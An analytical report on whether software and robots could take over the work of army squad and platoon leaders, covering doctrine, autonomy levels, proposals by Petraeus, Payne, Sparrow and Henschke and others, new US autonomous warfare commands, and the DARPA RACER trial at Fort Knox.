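# Human-machine integrated command: robots as squad and platoon leaders, and one commander over many unmanned teams

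## What squad and platoon leaders do

Human-machine integrated command is a proposed system in which people and software share the work of directing soldiers and robots in small army units. The robots are unmanned ground or air vehicles. Some of its advocates want software, or an officer in a distant command centre, to take over work that sergeants and lieutenants now do at the front. Some also want one officer to supervise many groups of robots at once. How far this could go depends on what those sergeants and lieutenants do, which is much more than choosing where to move and what to shoot at.

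### Units, ranks and span of control

The U.S. Army manual *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (ATP 3-21.8, 2024) describes how American infantry units are organized. Battle Order's online archive lists a later version from June 2025. A rifle squad has nine soldiers, made up of a sergeant who leads it and two fire teams of four. Each fire team has a team leader, a rifleman, a grenadier and an automatic rifleman, who carries a light machine gun. Three rifle squads, a weapons squad with machine guns and anti-tank missiles, and a headquarters of three make a platoon of 39. The headquarters consists of the lieutenant who leads the platoon, its most experienced sergeant, who is second-in-command, and a radio operator. A medic and a two-person team that directs artillery and mortar fire normally join the platoon. Three platoons, a mortar section, a drone team and a headquarters make a company of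 100 to 200 soldiers, led by a captain.

In this arrangement, each leader gives orders directly to only a handful of people. A squad leader directs two team leaders rather than all eight soldiers, and a lieutenant deals mainly with four squad leaders and the platoon sergeant. Officers call the number of subordinates or units under one leader the span of control. The usual rule of thumb for fighting units is two to five, though attached specialists raise the actual number. The span is kept small partly because a leader has to keep each unit from blocking, losing track of or shooting at any other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of units. Four squads make six pairs, while eight make 28.

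The other part is the limit on one commander's attention. The US Army's doctrine on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), holds that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of decisions even if he did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, had already warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work until he can no longer do all of it.

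### A platoon attack, from order to aftermath

Suppose a captain tells a lieutenant at six in the evening that the company will attack at six the next morning. By the U.S. Army rule, the lieutenant may spend only a third of those twelve hours on planning, which leaves eight for the squads. So the lieutenant first sends out a warning order, a short notice of what is coming, and the squad leaders start their own planning before the platoon's plan exists. The Army calls the whole sequence troop leading procedures: receive the mission, warn the squads, make a tentative plan, start any necessary movement, reconnoitre, complete the plan, issue the order, then supervise and refine.

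The tentative plan starts from an analysis of the mission, the enemy, the terrain and weather, the available troops, the time left and the civilians in the area. A platoon has no staff, so the lieutenant depends on battalion headquarters for maps and estimates of the enemy. He or she then mentally rehearses the fight from the present position to the objective, working through each side's actions and reactions to find what could go wrong and which decisions will come up. Often the lieutenant has time to develop only one course of action. To reduce friendly fire, which the Army classes as an accident risk, leaders draw lines on the map across which nobody may shoot. Since any radio transmission may draw enemy fire, the lieutenant names up to four ways of communicating, in order of preference, which can include messengers and hand signals.

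The leader then gives the order. The U.S. Army wants this done in person if possible, on the ground itself or over a model of it, with the leader looking subordinates in the eye to check that each has understood. Squad leaders repeat back the mission, its purpose and their own tasks. The squads rehearse, at night if the attack will be at night, and the leaders inspect weapons, radios, water and medical kit. They may not delegate these inspections to anyone below a team leader.

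Once the attack begins, the platoon moves in formation until it nears the enemy and then splits. A support element fires to keep the defenders down while an assault element closes with them. The lieutenant holds the assault element under cover until that fire is suppressing the defenders. As the assault goes in, the supporting fire has to move just ahead of it. Shifting the fire too early lets the defenders recover, and shifting it too late hits the platoon's own soldiers. An assault that stops in the open to sort out problems may also lose far more people than one that keeps going.

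An example in the U.S. Army manual shows how much rearranging this can involve. A platoon has to open two lanes through a wire obstacle so that the rest of its company can attack. Two squads take up firing positions, and attached engineers blast gaps in the wire. The third squad then splits. Its leader takes one fire team and a machine gun through one gap, while the leader of the weapons squad takes the other fire team and a second machine gun through the other gap. When both groups hold the far side, the company's other two platoons pass through, and the captain arranges for a neighbouring company to cease fire from one of its positions.

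Throughout all of this, squad leaders tell the lieutenant the size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment of any enemy they see, and tell the platoon sergeant how much ammunition they have left and who is hurt. The lieutenant reports to the captain and keeps comparing the fight with the plan, checking whether the enemy is stronger than expected, whether the platoon is running late, and whether enough soldiers remain to finish.

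After the assault, the platoon prepares for a counterattack and counts its losses. The platoon sergeant runs the casualty collection point, directs the medic and stretcher teams, and sends up the casualty reports. Leaders redistribute the remaining ammunition, put soldiers back on the important weapons, and replace leaders who were killed or wounded. The U.S. Army plans these replacements in advance. An automatic rifleman must be ready to lead the team or squad, a team leader to lead the squad, and a squad leader to take over as platoon sergeant or platoon leader.

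The platoon also secures and searches prisoners, treats their wounds and sends them to the rear. The medic sorts the injured from both sides by priority of treatment. The U.S. Army requires commanders at every level to ensure that soldiers obey the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when they may use force. Soldiers should know those rules before they set out. Squad and platoon leaders carry out this duty largely by being with their soldiers. A squad leader controls the rate and direction of the squad's fire, and is usually the nearest person with the authority to stop a soldier who is about to shoot a prisoner.

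### Outside battle

Junior leaders spend most of their time in barracks, training or waiting. The lieutenant is responsible for the platoon's people and property. The platoon sergeant looks after morale, discipline and health, and coaches the squad leaders, who coach the team leaders. Team leaders make sure soldiers follow field discipline and take precautions against disease. The platoon must also make time to train soldiers in each squad to treat wounds until a medic arrives.

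This work affects the fighting. According to *ADP 6-0*, there are few shortcuts to trust, and soldiers give it to leaders whom they have seen do the job competently, look after them and share their hardship and danger. The U.S. Army also asserts that no amount of technology can replace competent leadership during operations, but the manual offers no evidence for this belief. Doctrine records what an army expects of its leaders, but it is a poor guide to how well tired lieutenants meet those expectations.

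### Three kinds of duty

Squad and platoon leaders make tactical decisions, lead people and answer for the result. The tactical decisions include the plan, the route, where to place weapons, when to shift fire and whether to press on or stop. Leading people means training soldiers, keeping them disciplined and cared for, and getting them to do dangerous things together. Superiors, and if necessary a court, hold the leader to account for the result. The U.S. Army makes a platoon leader responsible for everything the platoon "does or fails to do".

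Some jobs belong to more than one group. The attack order contains a tactical plan, but the lieutenant delivers it face to face partly to give the squad leaders confidence in it. Restraining unlawful violence requires judgement about a target, control over the soldiers, and someone who is accountable if it fails.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian Defence Force doctrine, which divides command along similar lines into five elements: responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Decision-making and leadership are things a commander does, while responsibility, authority and accountability are things a commander has. Decision-making corresponds to the tactical group and leadership to the work with people. The other three mostly concern answering for the result, although every order also depends on authority. Answering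 is therefore a position that somebody holds, and an observer could not tell who holds it by watching the platoon fight. The holder cannot delegate it either. Under *ADP 6-0*, commanders may delegate authority to subordinates but remain responsible for what those subordinates do.

Control is narrower than command. It means directing how others carry out a decision, and the Australian definition that Hepworth and colleagues cite extends it to units that do not normally belong to the person in control. In the attack on the wire, the weapons squad leader controls a fire team from another squad for as long as the breach lasts, directing its movement and fire. The team's own squad leader remains responsible for its training, discipline and leave.

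### Mission command and commander's intent

Most Western armies say they prefer to control loosely. Under mission command, a superior gives subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and lets them choose the method. The idea comes from nineteenth-century Prussia, where reformers saw that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. *ADP 6-0* lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders (which state the result, not the method), disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk.

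Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Suppose a captain orders a platoon to seize a hill before dawn so that the enemy cannot watch the road the battalion will use. The platoon finds the hill empty and the enemy's observers in a farmhouse beyond it. A lieutenant who knows the intent, and not just the task, will go for the farmhouse or at least call the captain instead of staying on the hill. Leaders below company level do not usually write an intent, but the U.S. Army expects squad and platoon leaders to understand the intent of the commanders one and two levels above them.

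How much freedom a commander gives subordinates depends on the operation, their training, trust, and how clear the legal and ethical position is. The Army's *ADP 6-0* lists breaches and helicopter assaults among the operations that may need central control, because many units must act at exactly the right time, while a pursuit leaves more room for initiative. Hepworth and colleagues quote other researchers who found considerable differences in practice between the Western armies that profess mission command. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" to whether several of its principles carry over to machines, depending on what the machine does and what part people play beside it.

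### Degrees of robot autonomy

Robots differ in how much direction they need. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a study for the Australian Army, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input and treats it as a spectrum. Teleoperation, in which a person steers the machine continuously, is at the low end. For example, a pilot in video goggles flies a small explosive drone into a trench.

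Under supervisory control, a person sets the robot a task, watches, and steps in when needed. A soldier might mark a route on a tablet for a tracked vehicle carrying ammunition, let it drive, and take over when it stops at a fallen tree. In autonomous action, the robot completes the task without further direction. The Israeli Harpy, a drone with a warhead, searches an area for radar signals and dives on a transmitter it finds. Hepworth and colleagues report that no definition of a fully autonomous weapon is universally accepted. The most cited definition, from the US Department of Defense, depends on whether the system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

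Two other phrases describe a person's role in a particular action, usually the decision to fire. A human is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for that person's approval before it acts. A human is "on the loop" if the machine will act unless that person stops it, which is a safeguard only when the person has time to notice and intervene. The phrases apply to each action separately, so a vehicle may drive itself across a field and still need a person's approval for every shot.

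Neads and colleagues distinguish "autonomy-in-motion", found in robots that move, from "autonomy-at-rest", found in software that processes information. A program that made a lieutenant's decisions would be an example of autonomy-at-rest, whether its squads were made up of soldiers or robots.

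## Who proposes to change junior command, and how

Proposals to change junior command describe four arrangements, which differ in who or what leads and in whether the subordinates are robots or soldiers. The term "human-machine teaming" covers all four, so two officers can both support it and have very different platoons in mind.

| Arrangement | Who makes the squad or platoon leader's decisions | Who is in danger |
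|---|---|---|
| Present leader, robots as subordinates | A sergeant or lieutenant at the front | The leader and nearby soldiers, though robots can go first |
| Remote leader, robots as subordinates | A person in a vehicle or command centre | Nobody at the point of contact, but operators and repair crews further back |
| Machine leader, robots as subordinates | Software, usually within limits that a human commander sets beforehand | Nobody at the point of contact, but the people who launch and repair the robots |
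| Machine leader, soldiers as subordinates | Software | The soldiers whom the software directs |

Civilians and enemy soldiers are in danger under all four. A distant officer could also lead soldiers at the front, but none of the proposals below recommends it.

The line between human-led and machine-led units can be unclear because every leader has a superior. If a captain sends a platoon of self-directing robots to take a hill, a person commands the robots, but no person does the lieutenant's work of choosing the route and deciding when to shift fire. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) point out in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that the same unit can look human-led or machine-led depending on where one draws its boundary. For junior command, the distinction depends on who does the squad or platoon leader's own job.

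### Robots under a leader at the front

The most cautious proposal keeps every leader in place and adds robots. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) imagine an infantry company in the Indo-Pacific in 2028. Jensen, who teaches at Marine Corps University, and Kwon, a major general at Army headquarters, wrote in a personal capacity. Their squads combine soldiers with self-driving vehicles that carry sensors, mortars and attack drones. The captain studies data from small drones and satellites, picks the ground that will protect the company's flank and assigns a platoon to it. Software then suggests where the platoon could best engage the enemy, based on terrain, the unit's readiness, doctrine and past battles. Platoon leaders refine these suggestions and issue orders through the same troop leading procedures lieutenants use now.

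Jensen and Kwon say that this augments mission command rather than replacing it. They suggest that a soldier could one day give a commander's intent to a swarm of robots and get back an estimate of the chance of success. For this to work, the soldier and the software would need common points of reference, so Jensen and Kwon want the Army to build a library of the decisions officers make in exercises and wargames. Most of their other recommendations are about teaching soldiers tactics and how to work with data. They use the 2028 company as an illustration and report no trial of it.

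Dave Rowland, a retired colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, start from similar mixed units but propose a more radical change. They published their analysis with the Modern War Institute at West Point on 29 September 2026, and Military Times summarized it. Drones and other sensors now watch the battlefield almost constantly, and long-range weapons can hit what they find, so a brigade of several thousand soldiers can no longer gather its forces safely. Rowland and Hester want robots to go ahead to find enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes, and to carry supplies across exposed ground. But a brigade cannot use large numbers of robots if each needs a soldier to steer it all the time. Soldiers would therefore progress from operating single systems to supervising several, then to coordinating mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and finally to commanding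 autonomous formations through mission command.

The early steps keep the sergeant and the lieutenant in their current roles. By the last step, software has to work out how to carry out the mission, which is the lieutenant's job under mission command. Rowland and Hester do not claim that the technology is ready. They note that most of Ukraine's ground robots, which carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy. They want brigades to train with large numbers of robots anyway, so that the failures happen at home.

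### Distant commanders and self-directing formations

Remote leaders have already directed robots in battle. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade opened an assault near Kharkiv using only unmanned systems. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions by hand. David Petraeus, a retired US general and former CIA director, and his co-author Flanagan describe the attack in their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Autonomous Battlefield*, and expect a much bigger change to follow.

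They forecast formations the size of a platoon or even a battalion, in which air, ground and sea robots coordinate with each other and carry on when jamming cuts their links. The commander would set in advance what the formation may attack, where and for how long it may operate, when it must abort, and what it should do in unforeseen situations. For example, the formation might be free to strike armoured vehicles moving in a certain corridor, but need a person's confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. As long as the link held, the commander could give the robots a new task or call them off.

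Petraeus and Flanagan compare this to delegating to a trusted subordinate, but with far more exact planning. They want people to decide when to escalate, how to treat the population and whether a strike serves its political purpose. Software in their formations would make smaller decisions, including most of those a lieutenant makes during an attack. They acknowledge that little of this exists. Drones with AI-assisted targeting number in the thousands, among millions that people control remotely.

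TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) quotes Petraeus telling a podcast in October that armies will have "agentic AI staff officers" in four years' time. Staff officers gather information, draft plans and coordinate units on a commander's behalf. Platoons have none, so this software would first change headquarters at battalion level and above. In May, however, Petraeus had also described a central system that takes data from autonomous sensors and directs weapons with little or no human involvement. Such a system would take decisions away from junior leaders as well.

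Nichols, an American with a long career in cyber and special operations, argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that armed forces should stop calling AI a tool and treat AI agents as subordinates. An agent is an AI model with added tools, memory and the ability to plan in steps. Nichols runs dozens of them on home computers as a hobby, to find underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. Nichols says a commander should learn what each agent can do, give it an intent within those abilities, and build trust by watching how it performs when cut off. The commander has to check each task separately because the abilities are so uneven. Nichols cites one model that solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task.

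Nichols keeps a person in command of the "agentic warfighters". Giving an order to an agent does not make the agent answerable for the result, so the human commander must own every authority and every risk. The hobby project is a weak test of the idea because the hardware buyers are not under fire and a mistake costs only money.

### A machine in the lieutenant's place

In a 2020 essay, Ken Payne of the Defence Studies Department at King's College London imagined a machine doing the tactical leader's job. He started from mosaic warfare, a concept from the US military research agency DARPA in which a tactical leader assesses the current fight, designs a package of capabilities to win it, and calls them forward from a reserve. Payne supposed that the leader, the capabilities and the call for reinforcements were all automated. Code is easy to copy into any number of cheap machines, finds patterns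 in masses of data, and reacts faster than people. A human who had to approve each reinforcement would only slow the robots down. People would therefore set the goals and rules of engagement in advance, which Payne calls being "before the loop".

Payne expected robots to dominate combat first in the air and under the sea. On land, they would begin by joining human platoons and squads. He called this vision speculative and "far distant", and wrote that the best AI of the day was closer to an abacus than to the Terminator. He also worried that if machines held the junior posts, it was unclear where future generals would learn to lead people, as Britain's most senior officers have done throughout their careers.

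In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) is much less cautious than Payne. He predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles, and that any country that keeps people in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. His argument depends on artificial general intelligence, software that does every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. If it arrives later, or handles the disorder of ground combat worse than office work, his prediction loses its basis.

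American writers often mention China as a rival that may move faster. Jensen and Kwon, like Petraeus and Flanagan, describe Chinese interest in "intelligentized warfare", which means building AI into command, targeting and the coordination of forces. Nichols claims that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders whom its leader no longer trusts, but he gives this only half a sentence and does not say what the tests involve or how senior the commanders are. None of these American accounts describes a Chinese plan to replace squad or platoon leaders, and if political distrust is the motive, the military is more likely to replace generals than lieutenants.

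### Machines in command of soldiers

Major Andy Bell of the British Army imagined an autonomous armoured vehicle with the rank of corporal in *Could Autonomous Systems Hold Rank?*, a runner-up in a 2019 essay competition run by the website Wavell Room. In his scenario, set in 2050, the vehicle carries eight infantry soldiers. It receives information from company, battlegroup and brigade, keeps changing the plan, and sends each soldier personal orders through a headset. When the soldiers get out, it supports them with its cannon and guides them to the objective.

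Bell thinks a machine could plausibly command a section, the British equivalent of a squad, because the job involves a specific mission and a limited number of people. He is much less sure about a battlegroup or brigade. He sees the main barriers as social, above all trust, shared danger and accountability. He also asks why an army with machines good enough to lead would put soldiers under them at all, and answers that robots will eventually fight high-intensity wars by themselves, while soldiers remain for work that involves dealing with people. This answer weakens his own scenario, because a machine corporal would be least useful in peacekeeping and work among civilians.

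Sparrow and Henschke better explain why human soldiers would still be there. They argue that AI is advancing faster than robotics, so machines can take over thinking sooner than climbing stairs, loading guns or crossing mud. An army would then, they say, get more from a team in which a machine does the thinking and people do the physical work, which they call a minotaur. They contrast it with the "centaur" of the American analyst Paul Scharre, in which a person directs the machines. In Amazon's warehouses, software already decides what to fetch and from where, and people fetch it.

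A machine could come to lead a squad without any general appointing it. The US Army has looked into AI that detects targets and advises soldiers through a headset. People tend to trust a system that has usually been right, and a soldier who overrules it may endanger the rest of the squad. Sparrow and Henschke expect its advice to acquire the force of orders over time. This is the most convincing part of their case, because each step is small and has a sensible reason behind it. Their warehouse comparison is weaker, because Amazon can arrange its shelves to suit the software, while an enemy will try to make conditions harder for it. They also accept that simulations do not yet represent real terrain and units accurately.

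They find it troubling that a machine commander might treat people merely as means or hold arbitrary power over them, although they concede that human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes. They also think it is hard to reject machine command while accepting autonomous weapons, since letting a machine kill people seems harder to justify than letting it give them orders.

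### What the US Army wants to keep with people

The Army says it wants robots to take over dangerous tasks and leave the important judgements to people. In the summer of 2023, General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, told soldiers at Fort Liberty that the Army should "never again trade blood for first contact", meaning when a unit first meets the enemy, according to Army Times. His examples were roadside bombs, minefields, ambushes and river crossings. He wanted to free soldiers for ethical decision-making in combat, which he said only they can do, and added, "We're never going to offload that on a robot."

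Rainey was explaining which risks to move onto machines, not prescribing who should lead a platoon. His rule would stop software from deciding whether a man with his hands half-raised is surrendering, but would not obviously stop it from choosing the platoon's route or deciding when a machine gun should shift fire. Rainey's deputy, Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, was less definite about the roles. He thought sometimes a robot should put the human in a good position to act, and at other times the human should do this for the robot, as a handler does for a working dog.

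Other American examples also reserve the decision to fire for people and leave open the many other decisions that a junior leader makes. Military Times reports that in a recent breaching trial at Fort Bragg, a counter-drone turret used a weapon that needed a person's authorization. According to TechSpot, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, says that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. The infantry manual's assertion that technology cannot replace competent leadership covers more of the junior leader's job, but it is general enough to fit almost any division of work between people and machines.

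Some sceptics object to mission command for machines. In a paper summarized by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), Bunker observes that the theorists behind mission command never imagined armed robots. They wrote for people, who, unlike machines, understand honour and self-sacrifice. Bunker wants a full review of how the doctrine would work with autonomous systems, including whether armies could ever fully trust machines with decisions that people used to make.

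### Which reasons support which arrangement

Saving lives is the strongest reason for putting robots in front, whoever commands them. When the leader is present, robots only partly reduce the danger, because the leader and the soldiers still have to follow them. When the leader is remote, nobody needs to be at the front. Replacing a remote leader with software therefore saves no more lives there, although it might keep an attack going after the link fails. A machine sergeant would take one person out of danger but leave the squad's other eight soldiers in it. Sparrow and Henschke argue that faster recognition of targets would protect those eight and prevent friendly fire. It might, but the same software could warn a human sergeant, so their case for machine command depends on the sergeant being too slow to use the warning or too likely to ignore it.

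The argument from speed favours a machine leader mainly when it commands robots. Lacey's evidence is Maven, an American targeting system, which he says made targeting five times faster, and then ten times faster again once the military added a language model. It helped US forces plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Targeting is largely sorting data, but a platoon breaching a wire obstacle also has to wait for engineers to blast the gaps and for soldiers to run through them, and a quicker leader does not speed up that work. Robots could respond almost as quickly as the software decides. Where planning is the slow part, Jensen and Kwon's lieutenant with planning software would save much of that time and still make the decision. But Petraeus and Flanagan warn that autonomous systems on both sides could answer each other's attacks and escalate a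 fight within minutes, without any commander intending it.

A shortage of soldiers is a reason to have one person direct many robots. Petraeus expects autonomy to reduce the need for drone pilots, and Rowland and Hester make the same point about brigades. If every robot needs its own operator, the army saves no labour, even if it saves lives. Putting machines in charge of soldiers would save very little labour. Replacing the lieutenant and four squad leaders in a platoon of 39 would free five people, or 13 per cent, before counting the technicians who maintain the machines. If Sparrow and Henschke are right that robпоt bodies are the weak point, the army would still need the other 34 soldiers.

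Units that spread out to survive are harder to direct from a distance, especially under jamming, so it becomes more valuable to have a person or machine on the spot that can make decisions. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that they will lose the link within minutes. This favours software that can direct robots where no people are nearby over a remote leader who has to steer them. It does not justify giving a squad of soldiers a machine leader, because the squad already has a sergeant on the spot who can act without waiting for orders.

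### The new autonomous warfare commands

On 30 September 2026, the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for Autonomous Warfare Command. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command is meant to get autonomous and robotic systems into the armed forces faster. Hegseth wants to tie buying equipment more closely to operations, so that soldiers, engineers and companies can adapt the equipment together. Project Agincourt, the effort to set up the command, has a deadline of 1 October 2027.

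According to Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth's two-page memorandum would give the command its own personnel, budget and power to buy equipment, as well as dedicated careers for officers and enlisted soldiers. The command would support the existing regional commands, such as Central Command. It is still a concept, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and some of its budget and buying powers may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command under a different name, with more limited buying powers.

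On 1 October, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) reports that a three-star general will lead the command, which will combine several research and modernization organizations. The command will develop ways of fighting with autonomous systems, and the Army wants its priority systems in service by fiscal year 2028. The Army will also create specialist jobs in drones and robotics.

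In their summaries of Hegseth's memorandum, Ryan and National Law Review mention no plan to replace squad or platoon leaders with software. National Law Review's summary of Telle's memorandum mentions none either. The measures they describe mostly concern money, equipment, organization and careers, and the new careers suggest that both commands expect to need more people who can work with robots.

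The Army's planned trials will raise the question of what junior leaders would do in autonomous units. III Corps, one of the Army's largest formations, will test an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company, and V Corps will test an autonomous breaching company. Other corps will test artillery, supply boats and aircraft. MeriTalk, which reported on the trials, does not say whether the new companies will have lieutenants or what those lieutenants would lead.

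## Whether a machine can make a junior leader's tactical decisions

An autonomous company could do without lieutenants only if software can make the decisions they make in an attack. The software would have to interpret the captain's order, make a plan, choose ground, coordinate movement, recognise when the plan has failed, and change it while still serving the commander's intent. In trials, software has done parts of the first four. There is little evidence that it can do the last two, beyond a fictional scenario and some robots that stop when they detect something.

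### Interpreting an order

Suppose a captain tells a platoon to secure a crossroads by first light so that supply trucks can get through. Software would have to turn that sentence, a map, the positions of neighbouring units and the rules already in force into a list of places, times, tasks and limits definite enough to plan from. Some items are easy to look up, such as the time of first light. The software would have to infer others that the captain never mentioned. For example, somebody has to check the road for mines, and an enemy machine gun 800 metres away can close the crossroads even if no enemy is standing on it.

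In August 2026, the Army Research Laboratory, the US Army's main research organization, demonstrated technologies in Maryland that let soldiers direct teams of air and ground robots in ordinary language, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. The laboratory wants the software to work out what the operator intends and to share what the robots find on maps that label objects and places. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* describes robots that respond to natural language while they assess battle damage. Such demonstrations show that robots can turn some sentences into tasks, but not how often they turn a sentence into the wrong task.

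A narrower language would reduce the errors. Hepworth and colleagues describe JSwarm, a command language for groups of robots whose structure comes from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. Its sentences translate directly into instructions a computer can process, but a commander can say only what the language has words for. Another safeguard, which platoons already use, is to have the subordinate repeat the mission back. This would catch a robot heading for the wrong crossroads, but not necessarily one that can repeat "so that supply trucks can get through" and has no plan to look for mines.

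### Making a plan

Planning software needs details of the mission, the available forces, the terrain and the time left, along with any intelligence on the enemy. It should produce one or more courses of action setting out who goes where, when, and to do what. In a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, an AI system built courses of action for a complex operation in under a minute, and its plans scored 97 per cent for viability. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 per cent, according to a War on the Rocks article on the future of military headquarters.

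A viable plan is one that could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A platoon's plan can meet those limits and still be a bad one, such as driving straight down the road towards a machine gun. One of the operators at Nellis called the machine's output an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to find the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the options unworkable.

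The conditions also favoured the software. The 97 per cent came from a single vendor's tool, after the vendor had cleaned up the spreadsheets, standardised the data and translated the written material. The time of under a minute apparently excludes this preparation. The whole effort lasted two weeks. War on the Rocks warns that the same kind of software could produce elegant but seriously flawed plans when intelligence is incomplete, and that an enemy could mislead it with decoys and false signals.

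The Nellis test covered headquarters work, where the difficulty is sorting too much information. A lieutenant has only four squads to track and more often has too little information, such as when nobody knows where the second machine gun is. Speed also matters less. A lieutenant who gets an order twelve hours before an attack may spend four hours planning. Saving 18 minutes, as at Nellis, would free 7.5 per cent of that time, which is useful but would not change how a platoon fights. The case for fast planning software is stronger in the middle of a battle, when the lieutenant may have only one minute, though the data are also at their worst then.

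The Army has its own experimental planning software, COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action"). The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes an experiment with it at Fort Irwin, California, which aimed to let soldiers and their leaders share plans and work on them in real time. The experiment tested an assistant for leaders, much like the planning aid in Jensen and Kwon's imagined company, so it does not show what would happen if nobody reviewed the plan.

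### Choosing ground and coordinating movement

When positioning a vehicle, a platoon leader needs to know whether it can cross the terrain, who can see it there, what it can hit from there and how it will get out. Software that chooses a position for each robot therefore needs elevation data, recent images, data from the robots' own sensors, weapon ranges and suspected enemy positions. It can calculate lines of sight from an elevation map much faster than a person can read contour lines, but the map will not show recent changes, such as a ditch the enemy dug the night before.

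Even driving is hard for a robot away from roads. Mike McGinty runs Digital Concepts Engineering, a British company whose robots the British Army has bought. He says a robot that sees a line on the ground has to work out whether it is a hole, a log, a burn mark, a shadow, a crocodile or a person. He thinks ground robots for war are much harder to build than self-driving cars, and that another company will achieve full autonomy before his does. JawaPos' *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan* (2026) relays his remarks from Business Insider.

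To coordinate movement, software also has to track where each robot is, what it can see and whether it has reached its place, then choose which robot moves next. Usually one element watches or fires while another moves, so if a robot gets stuck, the robot relying on it for cover should wait. The software must also keep each robot out of the others' line of fire.

DARPA has made the most progress on driving. Its RACER programme began in 2021 and produced software that can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. *RACER's Finish Line* (Shortridge, 2026) says the software drives off-road without GPS or pre-mapped routes. According to DARPA's *racer finish line*, it predicts what is likely to happen next even when information is incomplete, much as a human driver does. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that soldiers playing the enemy in a November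 2025 exercise at Fort Irwin sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance.

### The RACER trial at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, DARPA tested four RACER vehicles as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find the enemy. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* attributes the request to European allies instead.

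The trial began with a simulated threat warning based on satellite images. An operator gave the team its mission. To set a route, the operator only has to mark a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles read the terrain with their own sensors, according to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. One vehicle drove ahead, carrying a drone in a closed box, while the other three waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped for orders. Two of the waiting vehicles moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target on a nearby hill about 275 metres away. As the lead vehicle went over the crest, the last one came forward.

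Operators watched the vehicles' movements and communications from a room. For each detection, they received a cropped image of what the robot had seen, and a person had to approve the shot. Jason Gregory of DARPA told reporters that all movement and detection was autonomous.

| Decision at Fort Knox | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to send the team, and to which area | The operator |
| Which corridor to use | The operator |
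| The exact path over the ground | The vehicles |
| Whether something might be a target | The vehicles |
| Whether to attack it | The operator |
| To send one vehicle ahead and hold three back | Unpublished |
| When the covering vehicles should move up | Unpublished |

The last two decisions are the core of a squad leader's job. OKDiario gives the fullest account of the trial but does not report whether the software, the operator or the engineers made those two decisions. If the software assessed the hill and chose to send one vehicle first, it made a tactical decision. If an engineer wrote the sequence beforehand, the vehicles carried out a drill, which is useful but closer to what a well-trained private does.

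This was also a demonstration, with about two dozen military and government visitors watching. The Army called it the first complete test of the system, from satellite image to the ground, but published no figures for hits, misses or response times. Nothing in the reported sequence forced the team to abandon its plan. DARPA scheduled another test for December, with serving soldiers, to get their opinions. It would matter more whether that test included an opponent trying to ambush the lead vehicle.

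### Recognising that the plan has failed

Every plan rests on assumptions, for example that supporting fire will suppress the defenders. To detect that a plan is failing, software needs a list of those assumptions, an observable sign for each, and a threshold for raising an alarm. Some signs are easy to measure, such as lateness, remaining ammunition and the number of robots still moving, but others are ambiguous. If the defenders stop shooting, the fire may have suppressed them, they may have left, or they may be waiting for the assault to reach open ground.

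Choosing the alarm threshold is also difficult. Software might check 100 attacks, ten of which have gone wrong. If it detects nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in ten of the sound attacks, it will raise nine correct alarms and nine false ones. A commander who obeyed every alarm would halt nine attacks that were going well, some of them perhaps in the open. A less sensitive alarm would halt fewer sound attacks but let more failing ones continue. Lieutenants face the same trade-off, and many get it wrong, but they can also radio a squad leader who has gone quiet and ask what is happening.

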